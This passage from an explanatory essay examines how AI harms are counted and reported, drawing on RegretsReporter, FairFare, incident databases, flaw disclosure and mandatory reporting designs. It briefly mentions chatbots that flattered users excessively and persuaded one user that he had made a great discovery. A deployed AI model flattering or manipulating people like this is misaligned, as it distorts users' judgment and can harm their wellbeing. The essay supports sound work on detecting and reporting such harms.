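Over three months, the share of comments that reported errors fell from 79% to 30%. This is encouraging, but the figure covers only comments, and doctors may have tired of reporting the same faults. The company's controlled tests also suggest newer AI models as another reason for the improvement. Four versions of Hyperscribe, including ones with new instructions, all had median scores of 83% to 84%, and the score rose to about 95% only when the company switched to newer models.

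### Data that users already have

An outside body can sometimes get the missing denominator from users. Mozilla, the non-profit foundation behind the Firefox browser, did this with RegretsReporter, a browser extension that let people flag YouTube videos they regretted watching. It also recorded how many videos they watched and whether they had found them through a search or a recommendation. According to Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021), 37,380 volunteers took part between July 2020 and May 2021 and flagged 3,362 videos. Mozilla says elsewhere that only 1,662 of them filed a report.

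Mozilla emphasised that 71% of the reports were about videos YouTube had recommended. This proves little, because YouTube had said that recommendations account for at least 70% of viewing time. The rates of regret are better evidence. Volunteers regretted 13.9 of every 10,000 recommended videos they watched, compared with 9.6 of every 10,000 they found by searching. Some difference is to be expected, since people who search have said what they want.

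Volunteers in countries where English is not the main language reported 17.5 regrets per 10,000 videos, against 11.0 in English-speaking countries. The gap is far too large to be due to chance. But volunteers outside English-speaking countries would have produced the same gap if they were 60% more willing to report a bad video, and Mozilla acknowledges that cultural differences in reporting might partly explain it.

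People can regret watching a harmless video. Research assistants judged that YouTube should not have hosted or should not have recommended 12.2% of the videos the volunteers reported, or roughly two per 10,000 videos watched. YouTube estimated at the time that about 17 of every 10,000 views were of videos that broke its rules. If the volunteers' viewing was typical, they didn't report most of the rule-breaking videos they watched.

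FairFare avoids this problem because nobody has to notice a fault or decide to report it. Calacci, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FairFare*, built the tool with a union for ride-hail drivers in Colorado. A bill to make the companies more open had failed in 2023, and some organisers thought legislators had trusted the companies' lobbyists more because they could cite internal data. Drivers suspected that the companies were keeping too much of each fare, so the researchers set out to measure the *take rate*:

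take rate = platform's fees ÷ (price paid by the rider − tip) × 100

If a rider pays $24, including a $4 tip, and the platform keeps $6, the take rate is 6/20, or 30%.

The researchers first wanted passengers to scan a code in the car and enter what they had paid. Union members pointed out that a passenger might complain and the company could then remove the driver from the app. Instead, drivers linked their Uber accounts to FairFare through a company called Argyle, which retrieved their past rides, including the prices. The researchers checked the data by taking several rides themselves.

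Forty-five drivers supplied records of 76,625 rides, on which Uber's average take rate, its share of the fare, was 30%. In a survey, drivers guessed that Uber took 55% of their fares and said that 21% would be fair. The actual figure for those drivers was 33%, more than they thought fair but much less than they had guessed. The take rate fell from about 44% around 2021 and 2022 to about 24% in 2024.

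A union recruited the 45 drivers, so they may not be typical, however many rides they supplied. The researchers also left out rides on which Uber's fee was negative because it had given the passenger a discount. This raises the average, though the researchers do not say by how much.

Colorado passed a law requiring more openness in 2024. Organisers told the researchers that FairFare had influenced the law's wording and helped it pass. Calacci and colleagues warn that the organisers may have been reluctant to criticise a team they wanted to keep working with, and one of the researchers was a part-time organiser for the union. But the organisers did get a figure that did not come from the companies, which they had lacked in 2023.

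FairFare collected data only on the question its designers had chosen. If the ride-hailing app had been sending drivers down dangerous roads, the fare data would not have shown it. AIR is meant to catch unexpected problems like this, but it relies on people to report them.

### What news stories can show

The best-known collections of AI harms are based mainly on the news. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public and combines stories about the same event, while the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers news automatically. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reported that the AI Incident Database had more incidents in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, said that closer media attention explained part of the rise.

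More people were also using AI, and the database doesn't measure how much it was used. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) therefore recommends estimating exposure separately from harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes tracking each type of harm as epidemiologists track a disease, from its first rare cases through rapid growth. This method also needs better data on exposure.

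News stories can reveal harms that a survey of users would miss. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examined 499 incidents from two databases and found that most harmed people who were not using the AI system, such as the subjects of fake pornographic images. In 198 incidents, someone used the AI maliciously.

These proportions may reflect what journalists choose to cover as much as what AI does. A fake video of a politician makes a better story than someone's slow loss of the ability to work without a chatbot. The databases define an incident as a single event, which also tends to exclude harms that build up over months. Li and colleagues left out the OECD's monitor because nobody reviews its entries by hand and its definition of an incident is broader.

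Companies know about many more incidents than journalists do, but they rarely share them. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, says this is because a victim's lawyer would want to find a candid record of what went wrong. He advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing the risk of being sued. He advises governments to start with security incidents, where they already have experience working with companies.

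This might be the most that is politically achievable. But a company could follow the advice and fix a fault without telling the people it had already harmed. A government that collected only reports of security incidents would exclude Allan Brooks's report, because it didn't involve hacking.

### Other ways to collect reports

In 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a system of *flaw disclosure*, in which outside testers would have legal protection when they report faults in AI models. Testers need protection because searching for dangerous behaviour can break a company's terms of use. A reproducible fault is persuasive even when the total number of uses is unknown, and the company can start work on it after a single report.

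But testers find only the problems they look for, and few would talk to a chatbot for a month to see whether it persuaded them that they had made a great discovery. Dai and colleagues think AIR should borrow much from flaw disclosure systems, but they note that these systems are usually used to fix one flaw at a time rather than to find patterns.

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), base their design on government systems for tracking drug side effects and aviation accidents. Developers would have to report a short list of severe events, and anyone could voluntarily report less serious ones. A company that reported promptly and openly would not be punished unless it had been wilfully negligent. Reports would go to existing agencies where possible. The FDA, for example, would handle reports of faulty medical devices.

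Gailmard and colleagues want a short list of severe AI events because vague rules produce a flood of trivial reports. But someone has to write the list before the harm is known. In early 2025, few such lists would have included excessive flattery. Their design would leave such faults to voluntary reports, so catching them would depend largely on whether anyone studies those reports.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and a separate, easily accessible channel for the public, journalists and watchdogs. All three would record the same basic information, and an independent agency would investigate the most serious cases. CSET found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that could not be compared.

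Experience in aviation supports collecting reports through several channels. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that American reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Staff of the air traffic organisation supply 7% of all reports and extra details on another 7%.

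Wei and Heim also warn that one reporting system can rarely serve both learning and punishment. Pilots are more willing to admit mistakes to NASA's reporting system because doing so can protect them from penalties. This is a good reason to protect companies and their staff when they report their own errors. Such protection matters much less for the public, since people harmed by a chatbot have no mistake of their own to admit and may want the company punished.

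### How these systems could fail

A channel open to everyone could receive more reports than anyone can read. Software can group them, but in the hospital study its first attempt left almost a third of the comments ungrouped. At that rate, people would have to sort more than 30,000 of every 100,000 reports. CSET's public channel and an AIR for ChatGPT would be the most likely to have this problem. Flaw disclosure would bring in fewer reports, and FairFare has no complaints to read.

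Open reporting channels also attract false reports from competitors, campaigns and pranksters. Limiting each person to a few reports does not stop someone with hundreds of accounts. Faking data is harder in FairFare because the data come straight from Uber. In flaw disclosure, the company can check a report by trying to reproduce the fault.

An AIR administrator could estimate how many reports are genuine by checking a random sample. If it receives 5,000 reports, investigates 50 chosen at random and finds that 30 are genuine, it can estimate that about 60% of all the reports are genuine, with a 95% range of roughly 46% to 74%, or 2,300 to 3,700 reports. That may be precise enough to decide whether to act.

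Anonymous reports are harder to check, but many people would want to send them that way, since a transcript about someone's mental health, for example, reveals far more than a report of a sore arm. FairFare stores names separately from trip records and deletes a driver's data on request, but Calacci and colleagues acknowledge that a court could still order the release of information identifying the drivers. An administrator could reduce the risk by deleting names after checking each report, but it could then no longer ask people how things had turned out.

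Unequal reporting affects every design that waits for people to come forward. Better forms and more languages would help, but an administrator still would not know how many people stayed silent. To find out, the administrator has to contact some users at random, including people who have stopped using the product, or check a random sample of the system's work. Developers and hospitals can do this fairly easily, but an outside body would need their cooperation or a legal right to the data. Even mandatory reporting has the same problem, because a company that looks harder for incidents will report more of them.

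The administrator might also do nothing with the results. YouTube responded publicly to Mozilla's findings but never said whether it had changed its recommendations because of them. A developer that ran its own AIR could keep the findings secret. The developer would find them harder to ignore if it announced beforehand what pattern would make it withdraw an update, and then published the counts. However, campaigners would then know how many reports they needed to send.

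FairFare's organisers took their figures to the legislature, so they did not need Uber to agree with them. Most outside groups have no such ally, and many rely on grants. UberCheats, a browser extension that helped drivers spot discrepancies in their pay, no longer exists.
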